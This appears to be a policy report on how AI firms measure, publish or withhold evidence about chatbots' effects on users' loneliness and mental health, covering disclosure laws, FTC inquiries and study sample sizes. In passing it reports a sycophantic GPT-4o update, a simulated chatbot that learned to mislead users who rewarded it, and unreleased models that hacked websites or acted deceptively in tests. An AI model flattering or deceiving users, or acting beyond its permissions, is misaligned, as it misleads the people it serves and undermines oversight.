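The share of messages that involve a particular use is the right figure for describing what people mostly do with a product. The share of people who use it that way over a stated period is more useful for judging how many might be at risk. A firm that wants to reassure the public will usually prefer the share of messages, while a campaigner will prefer the share of people who have ever used the product that way.

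### Is it 0.15% or 1.2 million people?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of emotional attachment, and that 0.07%, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its estimates for the share of messages were smaller, at 0.03% for attachment and 0.01% for psychosis or mania. It would therefore be accurate to say either that signs of attachment appear in three messages out of 10,000 or that 1.2 million people show them each week.

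A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of attachment every week, the share for the year would still be 0.15%. If the group were entirely different each week, the share would be 7.8%, or about 62 million people. The true figure lies between the two, and OpenAI could narrow the range using its own logs.

Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But that range isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly figure, because many more people are prone to delusions than have an episode in a particular week.

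The large absolute numbers can also be misleading. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is several times the rate of possible psychosis or mania that OpenAI reported. Many of the 560,000 users in that group would probably have had symptoms without ChatGPT. To show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, OpenAI would have to compare similar people who used different versions of it or didn't use it at all.

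### How accurate figures can give a false picture

A firm can bias the evidence by choosing which questions to ask. In early 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence and, as the law required, child exploitation. It did not yet search for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company couldn't see how common disturbing conversations were. Some of its staff had debated in 2020 whether Replika, which then ran on OpenAI's technology, put vulnerable users at risk. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the reporters that some harm had been foreseen.

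Lawsuits give firms another reason not to study their products' effects, because internal research can be shown to a jury. In August 2026, lawyers for 29 US states suing Meta showed jurors a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers had redacted critical information on teenage safety before it went to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram (MLex, 2026). Mosseri defended Meta's commitment to transparency. If the employees' account is right, caution about litigation can keep findings even from the executive who could act on them.

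Firms then choose which results to release. Suppose an assistant makes its users lonelier by 0.05 SD, and the firm runs ten trials with 200 people in each group. In trials of that size, chance typically moves the result by about 0.1 SD, so around three of the ten will show loneliness falling. If the firm publishes only those three, they will show an average fall of about 0.06 SD, even though each is reported honestly and the assistant actually increases loneliness.

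Firms also choose when to publish. OpenAI published rates of distress among its users after it had replaced GPT-4o with a safer model, so readers learned about the problem and the improvement together.

Framing is easier to check, because readers can compare a summary with the results beneath it. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab listed six findings when they announced their studies in March 2025. The first was that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. The link between extended daily use and worse outcomes appeared in the fifth, after a sentence about users' personal circumstances. The Media Lab's later abstract presents that link as the main result. The announcement rightly warned that the link was only a correlation, but it would still have reassured a busy reader.

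### Who receives the money?

In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health. In an article excerpted by UC Riverside (2025), researchers called this "grantwashing", meaning that a firm funds research too small to find much and withholds the data that would help most. The grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918.

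The criticism of the grant amounts is fair for large trials. To reliably detect an effect of 0.1 SD on loneliness, a study would need about 1,570 people, even after adjusting for their starting scores. If it paid each of them $80 to give up AI for two weeks, as Zhao and colleagues paid their longer-break group, the payments alone would cost $125,600. But calling such research "doomed to be ineffective" goes too far, because an OpenAI grant paid the participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which produced some of the most unwelcome evidence yet about assistants.

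Funding may shape what gets published more through a firm's choice of researchers than through pressure on them to change results. Some psychologists run 15-minute experiments, which tend to find that AI companions relieve loneliness, and others run month-long trials, which mostly don't. A firm that funded only the first group would therefore get mostly favorable papers.

Firms also build ties with organisations that the public trusts. *Working the Refs*, by the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group critical of technology firms, describes how Meta supports parent and child-safety groups and features them in its publicity and its dealings with regulators. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) announced a collaboration with the main US body for psychologists. The collaboration may well make ChatGPT safer for teenagers, but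 it also gives the association a relationship to protect if it later needs to criticise the company.

### Evidence from drugs and social media

The best evidence that sponsorship affects results comes from medicine. A Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), combined earlier comparisons of company-sponsored and independent studies of drugs and medical devices. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would.

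Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks of quality, so poor methods don't explain the gap. Their conclusions matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias arose when researchers wrote up the studies. Part of the gap may not be bias, since companies may choose to test the products most likely to work.

AI firms have less reason than drug companies to distort the trials they run. A drug company usually needs favourable trials before it can sell a product, while OpenAI can sell ChatGPT without any. But OpenAI can also more easily leave a trial unpublished, because nobody expects to see one.

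Social media research is a closer comparison for chatbots. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or published with their employees. At least one author had such a tie in 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles mentioned one. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one author with such a tie.

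A small group of researchers accounts for most of these ties. Only 21% of the authors had any, and a tenth of them received 79% of the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. The same people often judge other researchers' work. About a third of the articles with an academic editor had an editor with industry ties, and none of those articles disclosed the ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one article in five was free of ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. The estimate is rough because it assumes anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named.

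A tie does not necessarily mean bias, though. The definition includes someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher on an unrelated subject, and the study did not test whether articles with ties reached conclusions more favourable to the firms. It found that ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, unusually rare in research on how the platforms work, and about average in research on mental health. Firms may have steered researchers towards user behaviour, or funded people who were already interested in it.

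If chatbot research followed the same pattern, researchers would publish many studies on which lonely people become attached to companions and few on which design features cause that attachment. Firms could run studies of design features far more easily than outsiders.

### Did Meta bury Project Mercury?

The most serious allegation of suppression concerns Facebook. In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran a study called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. The study became public through a lawsuit by US school districts. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (The National, 2025) reports that, according to the plaintiffs' filing, participants felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves with others less. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta then ended the research without publishing it and blamed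 the "existing media narrative" for the result, while an employee insisted privately that the conclusions were valid.

Meta agrees that it stopped the study but disputes the reason. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the methodology was flawed. In remarks quoted by LegalReader, he described Mercury as a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better because they expect to. Stone said the pilot did not overcome them, so Meta went no further.

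His objection is reasonable, and the phrase about the media may have referred to this. Someone who has read for years that Facebook is bad for her will expect a week without it to do her good. Deactivation experiments on chatbots have the same weakness.

But a flawed pilot is usually a reason to design a better study, and Meta could have published the result with its doubts. The filing also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. That statement is consistent with Mercury if the study covered Facebook users in general, but it left out something Congress would have wanted to know. When the filing became public in November 2025, the documents behind it were still sealed, and Meta called the filing's quotations cherry-picked.

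Later court documents show an attempt at Meta to plan a campaign against Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames smartphones and social media for worsening mental health among the young. *Meta Considered a 'Whisper Campaign' to Discredit Its Biggest Critic* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes notes from March 2023 meetings, which include a suggestion to "turn other academics against Haidt" and a plan to spread doubts indirectly so that they would reach the media. According to the notes, Meta's vice president of research was to work out how.

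There is no evidence that Meta carried out the plan. The notes mention getting "Gellman" to write a critical article, which may refer to the statistician Andrew Gelman. Gelman had criticised Haidt's research on his own blog, and he says Meta never contacted him. Even so, the notes make honest debate harder, because readers may now suspect any academic who finds Haidt's evidence weak.

### Why did researchers leave OpenAI?

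The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, describes his frustration with limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Unnamed sources said that at least one other member of the economics team had left in recent months.

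OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work on how people use AI, including where it may cause disruption. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but also take responsibility for the outcomes, since it puts AI into the world. Taking responsibility could mean doing more than publishing, or publishing less until a solution is ready.

Miles Brundage, who led a team at OpenAI on preparing for advanced AI, had left a year earlier. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team. Brundage wrote that he thought it was reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing, and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but that they had become too much for him. In 2023, Sam Altman had also objected to a paper that Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, had co-written, because he thought it criticised the company. The paper had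 already come out.

Another researcher, Zoë Hitzig, resigned in February 2026 over OpenAI's plans for advertising rather than over publishing. Scripps News quotes her warning that the company may already be eroding its principles "to maximize engagement", which could make users feel more dependent on AI.

Cunningham and Hitzig co-wrote the paper that put personal topics at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and neither appears to have disputed that figure since. None of these researchers has publicly accused OpenAI of holding back a study of users' wellbeing. If the company did discourage unwelcome findings about jobs, it might do the same with findings about loneliness, but the reports don't establish that.

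### Unfavourable results that firms did publish

OpenAI's work with MIT is the best evidence that a firm will publish unfavourable findings despite a conflict of interest. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) lists Jason Phang of OpenAI as a primary author and MIT researchers as contributors. The MIT team led the trial, but OpenAI employees put their names to it too. The trial linked heavier use to more loneliness, and OpenAI publicised it on its website when it could have published only the log study, which had a reassuring result.

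Anthropic's researchers likewise reported that users rated conversations that risked undermining their judgement higher than average. A company concerned only with its image would not have looked for this in its own product.

Meta also took part in a study that found benefits from quitting. Before the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers paid Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, while control groups deactivated theirs for one. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reported that users' emotional state improved by 0.06 SD without Facebook and 0.04 SD without Instagram.

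Meta ran two studies in the same year on the effect of leaving Facebook. It stopped one after a pilot, and the other was published. The most obvious difference is that Meta had agreed in advance to give outside academics the final say over what the published study reported. Even then, the results on emotional state took more than four years to appear.

These examples show that firms publish some unfavourable results, but not that they publish all of them. The results were all mild, and admitting to a small problem can make a firm look trustworthy at little risk. A finding that a product seriously harmed many of its users would be a much harder test of a firm's willingness to publish.

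### What do outsiders gain?

Critics of the firms have interests too. Haidt and at least one of his opponents have bestselling books to defend. The account of Project Mercury comes from Motley Rice, a law firm that is suing Meta and whose job is to choose the most damaging quotations. Both sides in such cases pay expert witnesses, and lawyers tend to hire experts whose views they already know. The New York Times, which published the most detailed account of OpenAI's flattering update, has been suing the company over copyright since 2023. The lawsuit doesn't make its reporting wrong, but it would matter if the unnamed employees' accounts were the only evidence.

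University researchers need publications and attention, and a striking result brings both. The subtitle of Zhang and colleagues' follow-up and the title of De Freitas and colleagues' loneliness paper both suggest more than the data support, and neither overstatement required pressure from a firm.

Ties to industry are also hard to avoid. The trial by Kirk and colleagues had an author at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose that Google and Meta covered conference accommodation for some of them, and that two of them belong to a university centre that has received money from Microsoft.

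Firms benefit when their rivals are embarrassed, and sometimes from rules that bind everyone. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, when Meta settled with US states in August 2026, it made 30% of the money, about $5.3 billion, depend partly on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits for teenagers. Meta argues that the protections work only if its rivals adopt them. Meta would also lose fewer teenagers to those rivals if they did.

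Outsiders' mistakes are easier to find, though. Zhang and colleagues published the coefficients that reveal the problem with their subtitle, and anyone with a budget can survey Character.AI users again, but nobody outside OpenAI can recalculate the 0.15%. This is a reason to trust a firm's figures less than an academic's, even if both have the same amount to gain.

### Suppression or silence?

| Claim | Evidence | How well established? |
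|---|---|---|
| Meta stopped a study after an unfavourable result | Court filing; Meta confirms that it stopped | Established, but the reason is in dispute |
| Meta staff planned to turn academics against a critic | Meeting notes filed in court | Intention documented; no sign that they acted on it |
| Lawyers removed teenage safety findings from a report to Instagram's head | Employees' chat, shown to a jury | Documented as a complaint |
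| OpenAI limited unwelcome research on the economy | A farewell message and unnamed sources | Plausible, but OpenAI disputes it |
| OpenAI hid a study showing harm to users' wellbeing | None in public | Inference from silence |
| Character.AI, Replika or xAI hid such a study | None in public | Inference from silence |

A firm's silence is still only weak evidence of bad results, and how weak depends on whether the firm has measured its users' wellbeing. Suppose 50 of 100 companion firms have measured it, 25 of those found harm, and firms publish only good results. Then 25 firms publish and 75 stay silent. Of the silent firms, 50 never measured wellbeing and 25 found harm, so a silent firm is twice as likely to have no results as to be withholding bad ones.

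Outsiders can infer more from a firm's silence if they know it has the numbers. In the example, every firm that measured and said nothing had found harm. Real firms also withhold good results, to protect trade secrets or avoid legal risk. If 10 of the 25 firms with good results did so, 25 of the 35 silent firms that had measured (71%) would still have found harm.

OpenAI certainly has the return rates for the flattering update, because employees described them to reporters, but it has chosen not to publish them. We don't know whether Character.AI has ever asked its users if they are lonely. A firm that has never asked may have no bad results to hide, but that doesn't show its app is harmless to someone who spends 80 minutes a day on it.

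## What would let outsiders check firms' claims?

California and New York both passed early laws on companion chatbots, but neither state makes firms publish data on their users' wellbeing. California will require firms to count how often they refer people to crisis services, and New York doesn't even require that. EU law gives researchers much stronger rights to data, but it was written for social media and search engines and covers few chatbots. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on data from users, court disclosures and whatever firms agree to share.

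### What the law makes firms disclose

| Law | Chatbots covered | What firms must disclose | Wellbeing data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Companions and probably some assistants | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | No, only referral counts |
| California, Adam's Law | The same, mainly if they admit under-18s | A child safety policy and, by 2029, a summary of an audit | No, the audit checks compliance |
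| New York, companion law | Companions, but not products mainly designed and marketed for efficiency or research | No reports or data | No, and no referral counts |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Those that belong to a very large platform or search engine | Data that approved researchers request | Possibly, if the firm has collected any |

*Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires firms to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. Firms must state how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The law bars them from including anything else, so the reports won't show how many users each firm has.

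A count of referrals could easily mislead. Suppose two firms have a million users each. At the first, 2,000 users express suicidal thoughts and the software detects 90% of them, which produces 1,800 referrals. At the second, 4,000 users do and the software detects 30%, which produces 1,200. The second firm has twice as many users in danger and worse software, but reports a third fewer referrals. Neither count would include users who are lonely but not suicidal.

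An earlier version of the California bill would also have made firms report how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. Outsiders would have learned more about the product from that number. The same version required regular independent audits, which the final law left out.

Adam's Law, which California's governor signed in September 2026, brought audits back for chatbots that children can use. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The enacted text requires firms to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). Firms need only consider "severe" psychological harms, so a rise in loneliness of 0.1 SD would not count.

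The auditor then checks whether the firm has followed the law, and the public gets a high-level summary. The full report stays confidential even if the state's attorney general obtains it, and the firm can redact trade secrets before handing it over. Firms with yearly revenue under $500 million need no audit until 2032, which probably exempts most specialist companion apps. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that firms that exclude children need only check ages and explain how they do it. Many companion firms will therefore face the lightest scrutiny, even though they already publish the least.

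In June 2026, California's SB 1119 still gave qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data and required a yearly public report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The enacted law contains neither provision. Industry groups had opposed a draft of the bill in the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), and OpenAI supported the final law. But many other provisions changed too, so this doesn't show that research access was the main obstacle.

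New York's law has been in force since November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Firms must try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, but they don't have to tell anyone how often they do so. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about feelings. ChatGPT may well fall outside this definition, although California's requires only that a chatbot be capable of meeting social needs.

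### Does EU law reach chatbots?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request a firm's unpublished data. They must be studying "systemic risks", which include serious harm to mental wellbeing. A national regulator checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests before it sends their request to the firm. Detailed rules in force since October 2025 list A/B test results as an example of the data researchers can request.

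The obstacle is the law's limited scope. Article 40 applies only to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. The law defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which a private chat with a bot does not do.

ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, by OpenAI's count, which is enough for it to be designated. But designating the search feature might not give researchers access to conversations that never involve a search. Researchers can get data on Grok more easily because it is built into X, a designated platform. Character.AI, with 20 million monthly users worldwide, would have been too small to be designated even if all of them had lived in the EU.

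Where Article 40 does apply, it covers only data the firm already holds, so researchers can't use it to make a firm ask its users whether they are lonely.

### What the FTC demanded

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can demand documents that no researcher could get. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, as Lennett (2025) reported in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. Replika's maker was not among the recipients. The FTC issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

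The FTC asked seven AI chatbot companies how they make money from engagement and how they measure harmful effects before and after release, particularly on children, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025). PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* reported that the companies had 45 days to answer.

If the companies answered fully, the FTC has known for about a year which of them have studied harm to their users. It appears to have published none of the answers. A similar study of social media and video firms began in December 2020 and produced a public report in September 2024. At that pace, findings on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

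The FTC can't publish trade secrets, but it could probably name the companies that have measured their users' wellbeing. Even without the results, outsiders could then tell whether a company that has published nothing on wellbeing had measured it.

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, begun in summer 2026, mainly concerns other risks. On 14 October it sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. It acted after several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify.

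The marketing documents are the most likely to be relevant to wellbeing, because the FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers. A firm could face FTC action if it had advertised its assistant as good for lonely people while holding evidence that it wasn't. But none of the documents is public. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

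### Getting data without the firm's permission

| Method | Who or what is missing | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Donated chat histories | People with the most intimate or embarrassing chats | High, because chats also describe friends and relatives who never agreed |
| Browser extensions | People who use chatbots mainly through phone apps | Depends on what the software can read |
| Paid deactivation | People who won't give up the chatbot for the money offered | Low, if researchers collect only surveys |
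| Litigation documents | Anything the firm never wrote down or the lawyers didn't choose | Can be high, and users have no say |

Researchers can reduce the bias in donated data by asking participants for less. Only 21% of the Character.AI users in the 2025 survey donated their chats, about 2,000 messages each. In the deactivation experiment, 74% of the people who answered the follow-up survey shared their ChatGPT usage records, which showed how much they had used it. People may be more willing to reveal how many conversations they had than what they said in them. The studies also recruited different people, so the type of data may not explain the whole gap.

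Usage records can't show what the conversations were about, so a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot discouraged someone from seeing friends needs the transcripts.

Browser extensions can record behaviour as it happens, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories. The one that Zhao and colleagues used could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but if someone switched to Gemini on her phone, the researchers would know only if she told them. Extensions are even less useful for companion apps that people use mostly on their phones.

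Firms can also block such tools. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed an extension that collected political adverts. Facebook said it had to protect privacy under a settlement with the FTC. An FTC official replied that the settlement didn't prevent the company from making exceptions for research in the public interest.

Paying people to deactivate their accounts needs the least cooperation from a firm and gives the best evidence of cause and effect. But it is expensive, and raising the payments wouldn't recruit people who can't make themselves stop using the product.

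These three methods let outsiders produce their own evidence, but they can't uncover a result that a firm has hidden. Lawsuits can, as Project Mercury showed, but they are a crude way to get data. In The New York Times' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The users hadn't agreed to this, and the public learned nothing about anyone's wellbeing because the lawyers were looking for copied articles.

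### Can firms make promises that are hard to break?

Suppose a firm tests a new personality for its companion chatbot. More users come back, but they also become lonelier, and the firm wants to hide this. Four kinds of commitment could make that harder.

**Preregistration** means publishing the plan for a study, including its main measure, before collecting the data. If the firm had registered loneliness as its main measure, readers would notice if it reported an improvement in mood instead. Registration also makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss. Zhao and colleagues had registered a separate prediction about loneliness, so critics can't say they picked that outcome afterwards from a long list.

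But the firm could avoid registering the study, or register it and never report the result. Drug companies left registered trials unreported for years. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the results that companies had to give the US drug regulator. Of the 38 trials with positive results, 37 had been published. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were unpublished, 11 had been written up as if they were positive, and three had been reported accurately. Turner's team could discover this only because the regulator already had every result.

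Publication rights for academic partners would work better after a study had begun than before. If the contract let the academics publish without the firm's approval, the finding on loneliness would become public. The firm's best chance to hide it would be before the study, by running a private pilot and inviting academics only if the result looked good.

Even academics with full publication rights depend on the firm to tell them what data exist. Michael Wagner, the independent observer of Meta's 2020 election studies, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta's staff knew what the company's data contained, but the academics often didn't know enough to ask about it.

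**Independent analysis of internal experiments** would give outsiders a complete list of a firm's A/B tests and let them choose which to examine. Suppose the firm ran 200 tests in a year that included a question about loneliness, and users did worse in 20 of them. If outsiders picked 30 tests at random, they would have a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If users did worse in only one test, the chance of finding it would be 15%. Random checks are therefore likely to expose a firm that often ignores harm, but they would probably miss a single buried study. Outsiders could improve their chances by always examining the tests behind major releases.

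The firm could leave the test off the list, but this would be risky. An experiment involving thousands of users leaves traces in release notes and software, and engineers would know about it, so an auditor could compare the list with this evidence.

**Secure access to logs** lets researchers analyse conversations on the firm's computers and take away only averages. They could check whether 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of emotional attachment each week, and whether they are the same people each time. To study loneliness, they would also need to survey users and link the answers to the logs, as OpenAI did for its work with MIT.

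Researchers would still need a way to tell whether the logs were complete. In 2021 Facebook apologised to academics because a dataset it had given them left out about half of its US users. The company called it a mistake, and a researcher in Italy noticed it only because the dataset didn't match other figures Facebook had published. A firm that wanted to mislead people could presumably make its published figures match the incomplete data.

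Of the four, independent analysis with a complete list would be the hardest for the firm to avoid, but it could avoid all four by never asking its users about loneliness.

### What firms say against disclosure

The strongest objection to letting outsiders see conversations is privacy, because removing names doesn't make the conversations anonymous. In 2006 AOL released the searches of about 650,000 people under code numbers, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Chats with an AI companion would reveal far more about a person than searches do.

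Outsiders could check most claims about wellbeing from averages alone, such as the average loneliness score for each version of a chatbot. When a claim depends on the text of conversations, researchers can work on the firm's computers or use conversations from people who agreed to share them.

Firms also worry about revealing trade secrets to rivals, such as which change raised retention by five points. In California, Adam's Law keeps audit reports confidential to protect "proprietary information". But a firm could disclose that one version left users 0.1 SD lonelier without explaining how it built that version. It could also wait a year to disclose the result, by which time the version would probably be out of date. Under Article 40, a firm that objects to a request because of trade secrets must suggest another way to provide the data, which seems a reasonable compromise.

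The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure could stop firms from doing research. Lawsuits already discourage research, and requiring firms to publish whatever they measure could discourage it further, because a firm that measured nothing would have nothing to publish.

Drug companies keep running trials that they have to report only because they need trials to sell a drug. Chatbot firms can sell their products without studying users' wellbeing, so a duty to publish would work only alongside a duty to measure. For example, firms could be required to ask a random sample of current and former users the same few questions every six months. Every large firm would then have results to publish, so none would look worse than its rivals just because it had collected them.

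Some firms would still fear lawsuits. Legislators could stop courts from treating the survey results as proof of wrongdoing, but this would take useful evidence away from people who had been harmed. A narrower protection would cover a firm that finds a problem, reports it promptly and tries to fix it. A firm that learned its chatbot was making people lonelier and released it anyway would still have to explain that decision in court.

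## Which evidence should decide a product or training change?

Usage data can establish whether a firm has repaired a broken feature, but not which personality a chatbot should have by default, because the version people return to most may also be the one they find hardest to leave. To decide that, a firm has to ask users about their lives over at least a month, and include more users than most studies have. Rare crises require a different approach, because no trial of ordinary size can detect a change in how often they happen.

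### Five decisions

| Decision | Evidence that should carry most weight | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a broken feature | An A/B test lasting days: do more people finish the task? | Little, if the firm and its users agree on what "working" means |
| Choose a default personality | A randomised comparison lasting a month or more, with surveys of everyone assigned | Effects that take a year to build up |
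| Add a reward signal | Models trained with and without it, compared on measures that played no part in training | Harm to a small group of users |
| Set limits for minors | Stress tests, clinical judgement and research on adults | How real teenagers respond |
| Respond to rare crises | Individual cases, clinicians' reviews and stress tests | How often the problem occurs |

If a file upload keeps failing and more people complete it after a repair, usage data is enough to justify the change without a wellbeing study. A default personality is harder to judge, and the verdict depends largely on what the firm asks users. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warmer versions more engaging but no more helpful, so a firm that asked only about helpfulness would have had little reason to prefer warmth. But asking about helpfulness doesn't protect against flattery. In the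 three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated conversations with the sycophantic version as more helpful.

A new reward signal affects every answer the model learns to give, and a firm can't check that signal with the same ratings it used for training. The check also has to cover unusual users, because the simulated experiment by Williams and colleagues produced a chatbot that misled only the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so.

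Limits for minors must rest on weaker evidence, because no ethics board would let researchers assign 13-year-olds to romantic role-play to see whether it harmed them. Acting early is easier to justify here because children are less able to weigh the risk and lose little without the feature. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on models released that August, OpenAI says it trains its models not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. The report also includes results from tests designed for under-18s, which OpenAI had not published before.

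In a rare crisis, a single conversation can be enough evidence to justify a change. If a chatbot gives someone instructions for self-harm, the firm should fix the problem without waiting to learn how often it happens.

### Who favours which rule?

Some firms optimise for use and deal with harm when it appears. In a 2023 paper, Chai Research counted longer conversations and higher retention as success and measured nothing about users' lives. OpenAI defended a milder version of this approach after withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, arguing that real-world use reveals subtle problems that its tests miss and promising to "keep moving quickly to fix issues". The approach works when harm is quick and visible, as the flattery was, but it works badly for slow harm, because users are unlikely to notice and report being 0.1 SD lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

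The opposite rule is to require proof of benefit before release, as regulators do for drugs. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) suggest that policymakers and standards bodies could set pre-release criteria, but they don't ask firms to prove that each product improves lives. A large firm has enough users to test for benefit. Five updates a year, each tested on 12,560 people, would involve fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. But a small companion app may not have 12,560 users, and a good spreadsheet assistant shouldn't have to raise anyone's life satisfaction. It is fairer to require proof of benefit when a firm advertises a benefit, for example by selling a companion as a remedy for loneliness.

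OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, which amounts to pursuing use within wellbeing limits. The company also promised in May 2025 to block launches over worrying behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Pursuing use within limits is probably the most workable rule for default personalities, provided the firm sets the limit as a number before it sees the results. A growth target with a number and a deadline, like the one in OpenAI's October 2025 memo, will usually take priority over a limit that has neither.

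The last option is to let users set their own goals. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want firms to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that serves users' long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the model acts as a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. OpenAI has taken a smaller step by letting people select a personality. In the 2020 debate over Replika, some OpenAI employees had taken a more permissive position, arguing that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted.

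Letting users choose how the assistant responds respects those who know what they want, but the firm still has to choose a default for everyone else. It also matters when people choose. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most participants picked the sycophantic version, and they did so right after trying it. Someone who decides in advance how she wants to be advised may choose differently from someone who has just enjoyed being told she was right.

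### How many people does a test need?

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. They also usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For a comparison of two average scores, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people. For a rate that changes from p₁ to p₂, the formula is:

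n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Change to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 SD in loneliness | 390 |
| 0.1 SD in loneliness | 1,570 |
| 0.05 SD in loneliness | 6,280 |
| Daily return, from 50% to 51% | 39,000 |
| Weekly signs of crisis, from 0.07% to 0.14% | 34,000 |
| Weekly signs of crisis, from 0.07% to 0.08% | 1.2 million |

Researchers need fewer participants to study loneliness if they ask people the same questions at the start and the end. If the starting and final scores have a correlation of r, they need (1 − r²) times as many people, or about half as many when r is 0.7.

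The last row uses OpenAI's estimate of how many weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 800 million users, a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% would be another 80,000 people a week. Only a firm can test for a rise that small, because outsiders can't assign 2.4 million people to different versions of ChatGPT or search the conversations for signs of a crisis.

Even the firm needs a larger study than the table shows, because its software misses some real cases and flags some users wrongly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the software catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags one user in 1,000. The false alarms then outnumber the real cases, and the firm needs about 3.9 million people in each group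 instead of 1.2 million.

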